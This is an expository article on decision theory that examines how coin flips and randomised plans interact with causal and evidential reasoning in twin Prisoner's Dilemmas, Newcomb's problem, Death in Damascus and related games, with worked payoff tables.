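A causal decision theorist can still treat acts as gambles on states, as Savage does, if she chooses the right states. Skyrms requires states that the agent cannot influence and that, together with her act, capture every causal condition relevant to the payoff. "He cooperates" and "he defects" meet this requirement in the twin game.

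The student's states, "pass" and "fail", do not meet it, but she can replace them with states describing what studying would do. Suppose studying never causes anyone to fail. The table below uses the same utilities as before, and its probabilities follow from this assumption and her chances of passing, which are 90% if she studies and 20% if she does not.

| | Would pass either way (0.2) | Would pass only by studying (0.7) | Would fail either way (0.1) |
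|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Do not study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

Studying is again worth 0.1 and not studying −0.6. The probabilities at the top of the table now apply to both rows, so each row is a gamble that corresponds to a single lottery. Not studying no longer dominates, because it is worse in the middle column.

Joyce (1999) reports two conditions, worked out by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, under which a causal decision theorist may use Savage's theorem. The agent must be certain what good or bad things would accompany each act in each state, and certain that the states would be the same whatever she did. If both conditions hold, the expected utility that Savage's axioms yield is the causal value of the act. Joyce adds that this changes the nature of the theorem, because Savage characterised expected utility maximisation by constraints on preferences alone, and Gibbard's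 conditions also concern what the agent believes about the effects of her acts.

Skyrms shows that an act's evidential value is the value Savage's formula gives once the agent has added the information that she does it. In the twin example, the formula gives 1.5 for cooperating while the woman is undecided. If she learns that she will cooperate, her credence that her twin cooperates rises to 0.9 and the formula gives 2.7. Evidential and causal decision theorists can thus use the same states and payoffs, and disagree only about whether to add this information before comparing acts.

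### Roulette wheels and horse races

In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a theory that uses both lotteries and gambles on events. The lecture notes *Subjective Probability* present it with a roulette wheel, whose probabilities everyone knows, and a horse race, whose probabilities people can only guess. The prize for each result of the race can be a lottery, which the wheel settles.

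One can write a coin flip between cooperating and defecting as a gamble on what the twin does. If the coin is fair and the twin cooperates, the agent has an even chance of 3 or 5, which is worth 4. If he defects, she has an even chance of 0 or 1, which is worth 0.5. As with an outright act, one still needs the probability that he cooperates to turn this gamble into a single lottery.

The theory applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions to lotteries and to lotteries over gambles, and adds three assumptions. First, a gamble must not become worse for the agent if the prize for one result of the race improves and the other prizes stay the same. Second, if she strictly prefers one lottery to another, she must also prefer a gamble that gives her the first lottery whatever the result of the race to one that always gives her the second. Third, she doesn't care whether someone spins the wheel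 before or after the race, which economists call the reversal-of-order axiom.

These assumptions imply that she behaves as if each horse had a definite probability of winning. We can find that probability by giving her a ticket that pays a prize worth 1 if the horse wins and a prize worth 0 if it loses. If the smallest chance of the better prize on the wheel she would accept in exchange is 30%, her probability for the horse is 0.3. Anscombe and Aumann can use the wheel's known probabilities as a scale, while Savage had to construct one from preferences among acts.

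### Whether the coin comes before or after the event

An agent with a definite credence q in an event has no reason to care about the order in which she averages over the event and a coin flip. Suppose a fair coin decides whether she bets on the event or against it, and a winning bet pays 1. If she values each bet first and then averages over the coin, her expected payoff is 0.5 · q + 0.5 · (1 − q) = 0.5. If she averages over the coin first, she has a half chance of winning whether or not the event happens, so her expected payoff is again 0.5.

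The order can matter if she has no definite credence. Suppose she knows only that the event's probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and she values each option by its lowest possible expected utility, a rule decision theorists often call Γ-maximin. A bet on the event is worth 0.3, because the event's probability could be that low. A bet against it is also worth 0.3, because the probability could be as high as 0.7.

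| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Worst expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the event | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Bet against the event | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Fair coin, averaged within each event | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If she averages the two bets' payoffs within each event, the flip is worth 0.5 whatever the event's probability. If she instead averages the values of the bets she could hold after the coin lands, the flip is worth 0.3, because each bet is worth 0.3. An agent who values the flip the second way violates the reversal-of-order axiom, because she treats a coin toss before the event as worse than one after it. An agent who accepts both the axiom and the worst-case rule values the flip at 0.5, more than either bet, and so has a reason to flip that someone with a definite credence never has.

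She also has a reason to want a fair coin. If the coin picks the bet on the event with probability 0.6, she wins with probability 0.6 if the event happens and 0.4 if it does not. At the lowest probability of the event, her chance of winning is 0.3 · 0.6 + 0.7 · 0.4 = 0.46. Any other bias also makes her lowest chance of winning less than 0.5.

Zollman illustrates the hedge with the traveller choosing between a short trip and a longer, safer one. Her route is usually delayed 20% of the time, but delays can reach 70% in bad weather like that forecast for the day, so she puts the probability of a delay between 0.2 and 0.7. The short trip is worth 1 without a delay and 0 with one, so its worst expected utility is 0.3. Suppose the long trip is now worth 0.2 without a delay and 0.9 with one, so its worst expected utility is 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.34. Choosing between the trips with a fair coin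 has a worst expected utility of 0.495, when the probability of a delay is 0.7, so she should let a friend flip one and book the trip it picks.

Then the friend tells her that the coin picked the short trip. That trip's worst expected utility is 0.3, so she now thinks she is worse off than before the toss and wishes she had booked the long trip. Zollman objects that such a traveller would rather not learn what she is going to do, and would want to toss the coin again. Someone with a definite credence never regrets a flip in this way, since she flips only between acts that she thinks are equally good.

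The argument for the axiom is that the order of the coin toss and the event doesn't change her chance of each outcome in each event. If there is a delay, she has an even chance of having booked either trip, whether her friend tossed the coin before or after the delay occurred. But in ordinary life the toss has to come first, since she must book a flight before she learns whether it is late. Unless she can avoid finding out how the coin fell, she will then value her trip at 0.3 or 0.34, and the value of 0.495 applies only until her friend tells her the result.

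Even with the axiom, a coin flip between two options is a hedge only if the options have their lowest values at different probabilities of the event. Suppose the woman knows only that her twin will cooperate with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and that this probability is the same whatever she does. Cooperating and defecting both have their lowest values at 0.3, where cooperating is worth 0.9, defecting 2.2 and a fair coin flip between them 1.55, their average. The coin flip is therefore not a hedge, and she should defect.

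The axiom is also plausible only if spinning the wheel before the race rather than after it doesn't affect how the horses run. If a jockey could see the wheel and ride accordingly, the order would change the agent's chances. The order would also change them if a twin's choice depended on how the agent's coin fell.

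## What the other agent's choice depends on

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the woman's plan is the probability she has decided to give each act. If she chooses an act outright, her plan gives that act a probability of one, so her plan and her act always agree. If she decides to flip a fair coin, her plan gives each act a probability of 1/2, but she does only one of them. A twin who "does what she does" might do whatever her coin makes her do, or he might flip a coin of his own. He could match her outright choices for years without giving her any hint of which he would do.

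### Five kinds of twin

Suppose she cooperates if her coin lands heads and defects if it lands tails. If her twin's choice is unrelated to hers, he cooperates with some probability q whatever she decides and however her coin lands. They both cooperate with probability q/2, she cooperates alone with probability (1 − q)/2, he cooperates alone with probability q/2, and they both defect with probability (1 − q)/2. With respective payoffs to her of 3, 0, 5 and 1, she gets 0.5 + 3.5q on average.

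A twin who tracks the woman's act does whatever she finally does, even if a coin picked it. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie imagines crossing a plain in a symmetric, deterministic universe and bumping into a double, whom Leslie at first takes for a mirror image. By throwing a stone, Leslie can make it certain that the double throws one too, without causing him to. If Leslie tossed a coin first, the double's coin would have to land the same way. Against a twin like this, the woman has an even chance of mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so her flip is worth 2.

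A twin may instead track her plan but flip a private coin, one that is independent of hers. Hofstadter's argument for cooperating suggests a twin of this kind. As Fourny (2017) explains it in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, whatever reasoning settles the answer for one player in a symmetric game also settles it for the other, so they will choose alike, and each should choose the act that is best if both do it. Fourny considers only outright acts. If the players may also randomise, the same reasoning can lead them to the same plan, but their separate coins may still land differently. When both flip fair coins, each of the four combinations of acts has probability 1/4, and the flip is worth (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

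They could also read a shared coin by the same rule, so that both cooperate on heads and both defect on tails. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, points out that two people can make a shared coin from two private ones. Each tosses a coin and sees both results, and both do one act if the results differ and the other if they match. With a fair shared coin, the woman again has an even chance of mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and her flip is worth 2.

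Finally, the twin may match the woman's choice only when she makes it without flipping a coin. If she flips, the twin cooperates with some probability r, however her coin lands, and flipping is worth 0.5 + 3.5r to her. If the twin always defects against people who flip coins, flipping is worth 0.5. Nozick's original statement of Newcomb's problem has a similar rule, under which the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the agent randomises.

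| The twin's choice | Both cooperate | Only she cooperates | Only he cooperates | Both defect | Value of a fair flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is unrelated to hers | q/2 | (1 − q)/2 | q/2 | (1 − q)/2 | 0.5 + 3.5q |
| Tracks her act | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Tracks her plan, with a private coin | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.25 |
| Follows a shared coin by the same rule | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
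| Matches outright acts only | r/2 | (1 − r)/2 | r/2 | (1 − r)/2 | 0.5 + 3.5r |

The values in the last column use the probabilities of his acts given that she flips. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether she should base her choice on these values.

If he always matches her outright acts, cooperating outright brings her 3 and defecting outright brings 1, so an even mixture of the two is worth 2. Her flip is equivalent to that mixture if he tracks the act it selects or they share a coin. It is not equivalent if they flip private coins or if flipping breaks the link between their choices, because she can then get 0 or 5, which she could never get by choosing outright. If flipping breaks the link and he cooperates with probability r = 3/7, the flip is also worth 2, but she still risks getting 0. If his choice is unrelated to hers whether or not she flips, the flip is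 again an even mixture of her outright acts, but those acts are now lotteries worth 3q and 1 + 4q, where q is the probability that he cooperates.

Suppose her twin matches her final act only nine times in ten, whether or not a coin picked it. When she flips, each kind of match has probability 0.45 and each kind of mismatch has probability 0.05. Her flip is therefore worth 2.05, which is still the average of the 2.7 and 1.4 that her outright acts are worth.

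### A game that rewards differing

The difference between the patterns is larger in a game where matching is bad. Suppose the twins are going on a picnic, and each can bring either bread or wine. They can't talk beforehand. Each gets 1 if they bring different things and 0 if they bring the same thing.

Against a perfect twin, bringing either item outright is worth 0, since they end up with two loaves or two bottles. Flipping a coin doesn't help if he tracks her act, or if they share a coin and read it by the same rule. A common rule could tell them to bring different things only if something distinguished them, such as one of them being the host. If he instead tracks her plan and flips a private coin, a fair flip is worth 1/2. It is also worth 1/2 if his choice is unrelated to hers or if flipping breaks the link, because half the time her coin then picks a different item from his, whatever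 he does.

With private coins, therefore, flipping is worth more than choosing either act outright. This doesn't contradict the standard argument against flipping, which assumes that each state has the same probability whatever she chooses. Here, he is certain to bring bread if she chooses bread outright, but only half likely to if she flips.

Plommer makes a similar point with the story of Death in Damascus. A man has an appointment with Death, whose book contains infallible predictions of where his victims will be. If Death could foresee only the probabilities with which the man chose a city, the man could flip a coin and have an even chance of escaping. Plommer argues that this would defeat the point of the story, which is that nobody can cheat Death, so Death must foresee where the man will actually go.

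The economist John Roemer proposed that people often choose the act that would be best if everybody did it. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2019) argue that this explains cooperation well in some settings, but not when people need to divide different tasks among themselves, as in the picnic game. Letting them randomise partly solves this problem.

Istrate's example is Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma". Each of twenty people may send in their name, and a person wins a prize only if nobody else sends one. If all of them or none of them send their names, nobody wins. If each sends a name with probability p, a given person wins with probability p(1 − p)¹⁹. The best common value of p is 1/20, which gives each person about a 1.9% chance of winning and leaves about a 62% chance that nobody wins.

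### Private coins and a common plan

Suppose that both agents do a first act with probability p and a second act with probability 1 − p, using private coins. Let a be the woman's payoff if both do the first act and d her payoff if both do the second. Let b be her payoff if she does the first act and he does the second, and c her payoff if it is the other way round. Since the coins are independent, her average payoff is

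p²·a + p(1 − p)·b + p(1 − p)·c + (1 − p)²·d

If she chose outright against a perfect twin, the first act would bring a and the second d, so the mixture of the two is worth p·a + (1 − p)·d. Subtracting this from the line above leaves

p(1 − p)·(b + c − a − d)

The formula is easier to understand by comparison with a shared coin, which always makes the two agents' choices match. If they use private coins instead, she does the first act while he does the second with probability p(1 − p), and the probability that both do the first act falls by the same amount. She therefore gets b instead of a with probability p(1 − p), and c instead of d with the same probability.

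For a fair flip in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula gives 1/4 · (0 + 5 − 3 − 1) = 0.25, the difference between 2.25 and 2. In the picnic game, it gives 1/4 · (1 + 1 − 0 − 0) = 1/2.

Flipping beats the mixture in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it doesn't beat cooperating outright. With a common plan to cooperate with probability p, her average payoff is 1 + 3p − p², which rises to 3 at p = 1. If defecting alone pays 8 instead of 5, her average payoff is 1 + 6p − 4p², and flipping a suitably weighted coin does beat cooperating outright.

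| Probability of cooperating | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 1 | 2.25 | 3 | 3.25 | 3 |

The best plan is to cooperate with probability 3/4. Both agents then cooperate with probability 9/16, each cooperates alone with probability 3/16, and both defect with probability 1/16. Her average payoff is (9·3 + 3·0 + 3·8 + 1·1)/16 = 3.25, which is more than the 3 she would get if both cooperated for certain.

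A small chance of defecting is worthwhile only if it gains more from mismatches than it loses from mutual defection. Near p = 1, each unit of probability moved from cooperating to defecting gains about b + c − a − d and loses a − d. The gain is larger when b + c exceeds 2a, meaning that the average of the temptation and the sucker's payoff is more than the reward. Hofstadter's extra condition on the Prisoner's Dilemma rules this out, so the game doesn't meet his definition when the payoff for defecting alone is 8, which makes the average 4.

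The gain from randomizing can be large. In one of Istrate's games, each player gets 10 if both do C and 6 if both do S. If they differ, the one who does C gets 100 and the other gets 200. Perfect twins who choose without randomizing always make the same choice, so each gets at most 10. If both flip fair private coins, each gets (10 + 100 + 200 + 6)/4 = 79 on average.

Istrate's "mixed Kantian agent" picks the plan that would be best if everyone followed it. She need not believe that the others' choices are correlated with hers, but she does the same calculation as an agent who expects her twin to share her plan. With two acts, she only has to find the highest point of a curve. Istrate proves that with many acts, even deciding whether some common plan reaches a given average payoff is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every game.

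When b + c is less than a + d, private coins make things worse. If the twins got 1 for bringing the same thing to the picnic and 0 for bringing different things, either outright act would guarantee 1 with a perfect twin, while fair private coins would give an expected payoff of 1/2. Istrate shows that the loss can grow quickly with the number of players and acts. If k players each choose at random among r equally good ways of matching, their payoff can fall by a factor of up to r^(k − 1), which is 100 for three players and ten ways.

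### Foreseeing the coin or only its odds

Plommer distinguishes "type-1" predictors, who can foresee the act that results from a randomised decision, from "type-2" predictors, who can foresee only its probabilities. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, make the same distinction between two ways of inspecting a robot that will play a game on its owner's behalf. Suppose the robot plays rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with probability 1/3. Its opponent, Alice, gains nothing from learning only these probabilities, but she wins every time if she can learn the robot's next move.

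The robot's owner, Bob, might instead build three robots that each always play a single move, and choose one at random. Alice can then learn the move by either kind of inspection, because Bob makes the random choice before she inspects the robot. The timing of a coin toss can therefore affect whether another agent tracks only the plan or also the resulting move.

Kovařík and colleagues also describe a game in which whether two people can trust each other depends on this distinction. Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000, and if it defects, Bob keeps her money. If she can foresee the robot's act, she lends only when it will cooperate. If she can foresee only the probabilities, Bob can make the robot cooperate just over 5/6 of the time. Lending is still barely worthwhile for her, since she would break even at exactly 5/6 (5/6 · 20 − 1/6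 · 100 = 0, in thousands of dollars), while Bob's expected gain rises from $20,000 to about $33,000. But inspecting the robot now gains her less than the $2,000 it costs in their example. They show that once both of them anticipate this, she refuses to lend, just as she would if she could not inspect the robot at all.

The same question arises in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent plans to take one box with probability 0.51 and both boxes otherwise. Her expected winnings depend on how the predictor responds to such plans.

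| The predictor's response | Expected winnings |
|---|---|
| Leaves the box empty because she is randomising | $490 |
| Fills the box because she will more probably take one | $1,000,490 |
| Fills the box with probability 0.51 | $510,490 |
| Foresees which act her device will pick | $510,490 |

Nozick's rule gives the first response. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, finds the rule unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty whenever the agent's reasoning involves logarithms. The rule also makes the result depend heavily on tiny differences in the plan. Someone who is certain to take one box gets the million, but lowering that probability to 0.999 reduces their expected winnings to $1.

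Plommer raises a similar worry about a predictor who would foresee the agent's act under her actual plan but lose all accuracy if she had any other plan. He thinks it implausible that an arbitrarily small change in a probability could destroy a reliable predictor's accuracy. But the second row of the table shows why one might want some rule against randomising, since the agent gets the million for certain and still has a 49% chance of the extra thousand.

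Neal attributes to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson the idea of filling the box with the same probability that the agent's plan gives to taking only that box. This rule gives the same expected value as foreseeing the act because b + c equals a + d in Newcomb's problem, where $0 and $1,001,000 add up to the same as $1,000,000 and $1,000. The lotteries are different, however. If the predictor follows Aaronson's rule, the agent has about a one in four chance of leaving with nothing and about the same chance of leaving with $1,001,000. If he foresees her act, she always gets either $1,000,000 or $1,000.

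It may be impossible to tell from a predictor's record whether he tracks acts or plans. Neal describes a group of people in which half take one box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. The predictor always knows which half a person is in but can't foresee what anyone's randomising device will pick. If he predicts one box for the first half and both boxes for the second, he is right about 80% of the people who take one box and 80% of those who take both.

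| | Takes one box | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| He predicts one box | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| He predicts both | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A worked example in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) gives the same four probabilities. Its agent is equally likely to make either choice, and the predictor is right about the choice itself 80% of the time. Someone who saw only the predictions and the acts could not tell the two cases apart. But a woman in Neal's group who knows that she plans to take one box with probability 0.8 can be sure that the opaque box is full. If her device then selects both boxes, the prediction was wrong and she gets $1,001,000.

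Whether a coin is private also depends on how much the other agent can foresee. Neal suggests that someone might take one box if the digits of her phone number have an even sum. The result seems random to her until she adds the digits, but a predictor who could simulate her thoughts in detail would already know it. A predictor who also simulated her surroundings might foresee an ordinary coin toss. Leslie thinks this would be extraordinarily hard in practice, because the simulation would have to include every trivial event nearby that could influence an attempt to choose at random.

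### Separate nodes for the plan and the act

One can draw these patterns as graphs, with a node for each variable and an arrow into it from each variable its probability directly depends on. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009) notes that if the only variables are the prediction and the choice, there are only two ways to break down their joint probabilities. One can multiply the probability of each choice by the probability of each prediction given that choice, or do the same starting with the prediction. Neither way includes the agent's plan, so neither can distinguish Neal's predictor from one who is 80% accurate about acts.

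MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use graphs in which an agent's act and the rule she follows are separate nodes. In one of their graphs of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents run the same source code, with arrows from the code to each agent's rule and from each rule to that agent's act. MacDermott and colleagues mostly consider rules without chance, but they note that a graph can represent a randomised plan if the agent observes a random source before she acts. An agent who decides by coin flip then follows the rule "cooperate on heads, defect on tails", and the graph has an extra arrow from the coin to her act.

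With private coins, the graph has two coins, each with an arrow to a different act, and the acts are connected only through the rules. Once she knows that she is following the coin-flip rule, she learns nothing more about what he will do from seeing her coin land heads. He cooperates with probability 1/2 whether it lands heads or tails. With a shared coin, the graph has one coin with an arrow to each act, so if she sees it land heads, she knows that he will cooperate. If his choice is unrelated to hers, nothing connects the two halves of the graph.

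If he matches only the acts she chooses outright, the arrow to him remains, but its effect depends on her rule. Nozick's predictor, for instance, responds to the agent's rule and leaves the box empty whenever that rule tells her to randomise.

If a twin tracks her act by watching and copying her, the graph should have an arrow from her act to his. But her act can't influence a prediction made yesterday, so a prediction that tracks her act must depend on her rule together with the coin, or with whatever earlier conditions fix how the coin will land. The graph then has the same shape as the graph for a shared coin, which is why the two patterns give the same probabilities.

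MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating every accurate prediction as depending on the agent's rule and not directly on her act. They argue from a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An agent who takes one box only when she sees that the million is missing will falsify any prediction of her act, but a predictor can still be right about what she would do *if* she saw the million. Similarly, if her act depends on a coin flip, the predictor can know what she would do on heads and on tails without knowing how the coin will land. He needs to know how it will land only to predict her act.

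### Which acts count as the same

The picnic game raises a difficulty for the idea that a twin does the same thing. Suppose someone writes "heads" on her loaf and his bottle, and "tails" on her bottle and his loaf. The picnic succeeds exactly when both bring an item with the same label. The labels don't change the picnic, and ordinary game theory treats the two descriptions as one game. Yet a twin who does "the same thing" ruins the picnic if that means bringing the same kind of item, and makes it a success if that means bringing the same label. One might object that the answer shouldn't depend on how the items are labelled.

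The reply is that the correlation is a fact about the two agents, which the payoffs alone may not reveal. Leslie's double is a mirror image, so when Leslie raises his right hand, the double raises his left. Someone who describes the hands as left and right would say the double always does the opposite, while someone who describes them as northern and southern might say he always does the same. Both would predict the same movements. If winning a prize required one of them to raise a right hand and the other a left, Leslie would win every time with the mirror-image double and never with a double who wasn't reversed.

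Using the private-coin formula therefore requires first stating which of his acts goes with which of hers, with a and d as the payoffs for the pairs that go together. If her twin matches the labels on the food, a and d are both 1, b and c are both 0, and a fair flip with private coins reduces her payoff from 1 to 1/2. If he matches the food itself, the flip raises her payoff from 0 to 1/2. The flip gives her 1/2 in both cases because swapping the names of two equally likely acts leaves the plan unchanged.

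In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs suggest which acts go together, since each player has one act that dominates the other. The payoffs don't suggest a pairing in the picnic game, where her bringing bread has the same role as his bringing bread and as his bringing wine. In other games, two natural ways of pairing the acts conflict. In a game Istrate takes from Roemer, two people choose between outings B and S. She gets 3 if both choose S and 2 if both choose B, while he prefers B by the same amount. If they choose different outings, each gets 1 when both chose their own favourite and 0 when both chose the other's.

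If the woman's twin always chooses the same outing as she does, she gets 2 or 3 by choosing outright. But a twin who reasons as she does may match her attitude instead, insisting on his favourite when she insists on hers and giving way when she gives way. She then gets 1 if they both insist and 0 if they both give way. If both flip fair private coins, she gets (2 + 0 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5 on average with either kind of twin. This is worse for her than choosing either outing outright if he matches her outing, but better if he matches her attitude.

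## The evidential value of a coin flip

An evidential decision theorist values an act by how things are likely to turn out given that she does it. If a coin picks the act, she knows that too, and Neal stresses that the evidential rule uses probabilities conditional on the act *together with whatever else the agent knows*. Suppose a coin picks A with probability p and B otherwise. The value of each act when the coin picks it is

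V(A, flip) = P(S₁ | A, flip)·u(A, S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A, flip)·u(A, Sₙ)

and likewise for B. The value of the flip is again the average of these two values, weighted by p and 1 − p.

The value of a coin flip depends on what the woman's twin does when she flips, which may differ from what he does when she chooses an act outright. Suppose he matches her outright acts nine times in ten, so that cooperating outright is worth 2.7 and defecting outright is worth 1.4. If he flips a private coin whenever she flips one, he cooperates with probability 1/2 however her coin lands. Cooperating is then worth 1.5 and defecting 3, so a fair flip is worth 2.25. It is easy to average the values for outright acts by mistake, which gives 2.05.

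### How a coin can remove an act's evidence

Wet grass is usually evidence of rain, but not for someone who has just run a sprinkler over the lawn. A coin flip can likewise stop an act from being evidence. If the woman cooperates without flipping a coin, she does so because of how she reasons, and her twin reasons the same way, so her act is evidence about his choice. If she cooperates because a coin landed heads, her reasoning explains only why she flipped the coin. She then learns nothing more about him from her act, unless his choice is also correlated with how the coin lands.

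Her decision to flip may still be evidence. A twin who reasons as she does has probably decided to flip as well, and a predictor may treat people who flip coins differently from everyone else.

Neal's group of randomisers shows how much this can matter in Newcomb's problem. The woman who plans to take one box with probability 0.8 knows that the opaque box is full whichever act her device picks. Before the device picks, the prediction still has an 80% chance of being right, which matches the predictor's record.

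Her plan is worth 0.8 · 1,000,000 + 0.2 · 1,001,000 = $1,000,200. If she had ignored what she knew about her plan and applied the predictor's 80% record to each act, she would have valued taking one box at $800,000, taking both at $201,000, and the plan at $680,200.

Even without a coin, an agent's act can stop being evidence about the prediction if she knows how the predictor works. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant is one, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore infer before she chooses that the opaque box is empty, and an evidential decision theorist would advise her to take both.

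Neal then supposes that she has just joined the department and doesn't know what her fellow students think. If she considers herself typical, her choice is evidence of what most of them would do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But if she chose by flipping a coin, the result would give her no evidence about the other students.

### Newcomb's problem with a fair coin

Suppose the predictor is always right about outright acts, so that taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. The value of letting a fair coin choose depends on how the predictor responds to coin-flipping.

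| The predictor's response to a fair coin | Possible winnings, all equally likely | Evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Foresees which act it picks | $1,000,000 or $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Fills the box if his own private coin lands heads | $1,000,000, $0, $1,001,000 or $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Leaves the box empty because she is randomising | $0 or $1,000 | $500 |

Leslie (1991) gives an example of the first kind of predictor. The chooser has faced the two boxes twenty thousand times, often deciding at the last moment as randomly as he could, and the predictor has been right every time. Given that record, the chooser's act remains evidence about what is in the box even if he uses a coin flip to choose the act.

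The difference between the first two rows is the difference between copying the result of one toss and tossing twice. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, develop a diagram language for decision problems in which copying a random result and repeating the random process are different operations. They model Newcomb's problem by adding the constraint that the prediction and the act agree, and find the evidential value of an act by further constraining the diagram to the cases in which the agent does it.

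An agent who urgently needs $1,000 and has little use for more should still prefer the predictor who foresees her act, because the predictor with a private coin leaves her with nothing a quarter of the time.

The coin flip's value of $500,500 doesn't depend on how accurate the predictor is. If he predicts the final act correctly with probability R, whether or not a coin picked it, then taking one box is worth $1,000,000R and taking both is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − R). A fair coin picks each equally often, so its value is the average of the two, which is $500,500 for every R because a more accurate predictor raises the value of one-boxing by as much as it lowers the value of two-boxing.

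If the agent flips a biased coin that picks one box with probability p, the value is 1,000 + 999,000p when the predictor foresees the act perfectly. The value is the same if he instead fills the box with probability p, the rule Neal attributes to Aaronson. Since the value rises with p, the evidential decision theorist takes one box outright. Neal observes that Aaronson's rule therefore keeps the point of Newcomb's problem, even though a predictor who follows it may be right only half the time.

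The third row uses Nozick's own rule, which he repeats in his letter in Gardner's column. Under this rule, an evidential decision theorist has a very strong reason not to flip, since a fair flip is worth even less than taking both boxes outright.

The opposite is true of a predictor who fills the box whenever the agent is more than 50% likely to take one box. Taking one box with probability 0.51 is then worth $1,000,490, and taking it with probability 0.501 is worth $1,000,499. The value rises towards $1,000,500 as the probability falls towards 1/2, but at exactly 1/2 the box is empty and the plan is worth $500. There is therefore no best plan, unless the predictor also fills the box for an agent who flips a fair coin.

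This rule looks contrived, but Neal argues that randomising could also help against a predictor who runs simulations. He thinks nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. If the simulations were somewhat unreliable and the predictor ran several to improve his prediction, the participant might do best to choose at random.

As a simplified example, suppose the predictor runs three simulations, each following the agent's plan with its own independent coin, and goes by the majority. If she takes both boxes with a small probability e, she gains an extra $1,000 with probability e. The opaque box is empty only if at least two of the simulations also take both, which has a probability of about 3e². The best value of e is about 1/6,000, which gains her about eight cents on average. With only one simulation, the opaque box would be empty with probability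 e, so any chance of taking both boxes would cost her far more than it gained.

### Obeying the coin after it falls

These calculations assume that the agent follows the result of the coin flip. But after the flip, she can recalculate the value of each act, and under the evidential rule it may then be better to ignore the result.

Suppose the predictor foresees her final act, including whether she obeys the coin. If the coin selects both boxes, obeying is worth $1,000 and disobeying is worth $1,000,000, so she disobeys. If it selects one box, she obeys. She therefore takes one box however the coin lands, and the $500,500 value of flipping doesn't apply to her because it assumed she would follow the coin.

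Now suppose that the predictor could see only her plan before the toss, and tossed a private coin to decide whether to fill the box. The box is full with probability 1/2 whatever she does now. Taking one box is worth $500,000 on average and taking both is worth $501,000, so an evidential decision theorist would take both even if her coin came up for one. A predictor who understood this about her would not have expected her to follow the coin. To make sure the coin decides, she could ask someone else to toss it and collect the boxes, which Zollman counts as a way of randomising.

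Zollman asks whether an agent will obey a coin flip, using a version of Death in Damascus in which an oracle predicts the traveller's city and sends Death there. If she flips a coin to escape, whether she is still content after it lands depends on what the oracle can foresee. If the oracle can foresee her later decision to follow the coin, she will be unhappy with whichever city the coin picked and will want to flip again. If the oracle could see into her mind only before the toss, she can follow the coin without regret.

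The traveller is content because the two cities are equally safe once the oracle can predict nothing further. But in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more than taking one when the predictor reaches that limit.

Zollman also notes that the traveller gains nothing from being uncertain about her own act. Going to Aleppo for certain would be just as good if the oracle could not foresee it. She uses a coin only because she cannot make her choice unpredictable to the oracle without also making it unpredictable to herself.

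### Whether evidential choosers end up richer

The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price defend evidential decision theory with a version of the argument that one-boxers end up richer. They add that causal decision theory therefore commits its followers to an option that everyone can see in advance does worse.

In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) replies with a game in which evidential choosers foreseeably do worse than followers of some causal theories. Somebody tosses a fair coin and shows it to the chooser but not to a demon. The chooser then publicly says "Up" or "Down", and the demon, who wants to be right, guesses how the coin landed. Before the game, the demon predicted almost infallibly what the chooser would say after heads and after tails. The table gives the chooser's payoffs.

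| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, the chooser should say Up, which brings at least 40, while Down brings nothing. The demon knows this, so what he learns from hearing "Up" depends on what he expects after tails. If he has predicted Up after tails as well, he learns nothing from hearing it and guesses by tossing a coin of his own. He also tosses a coin if he hears "Down", because he didn't expect it. If he has predicted Down after tails, he takes "Up" to mean heads and "Down" to mean tails. The chooser's expected payoffs after tails are therefore as follows.

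| After tails | Demon predicted Up | Demon predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

Since the prediction is almost certainly right, an evidential decision theorist compares 34 with 44 and says Down. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

Weatherson compares her with a follower of the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's causal theory. In a problem like this, the follower adds up each row and picks the larger total, which is 74 for Up against 66 for Down. This follower says Up however the coin lands, so the demon has to guess at random. The payoffs 40, 400, 40 and 28 are then equally likely and average 127.

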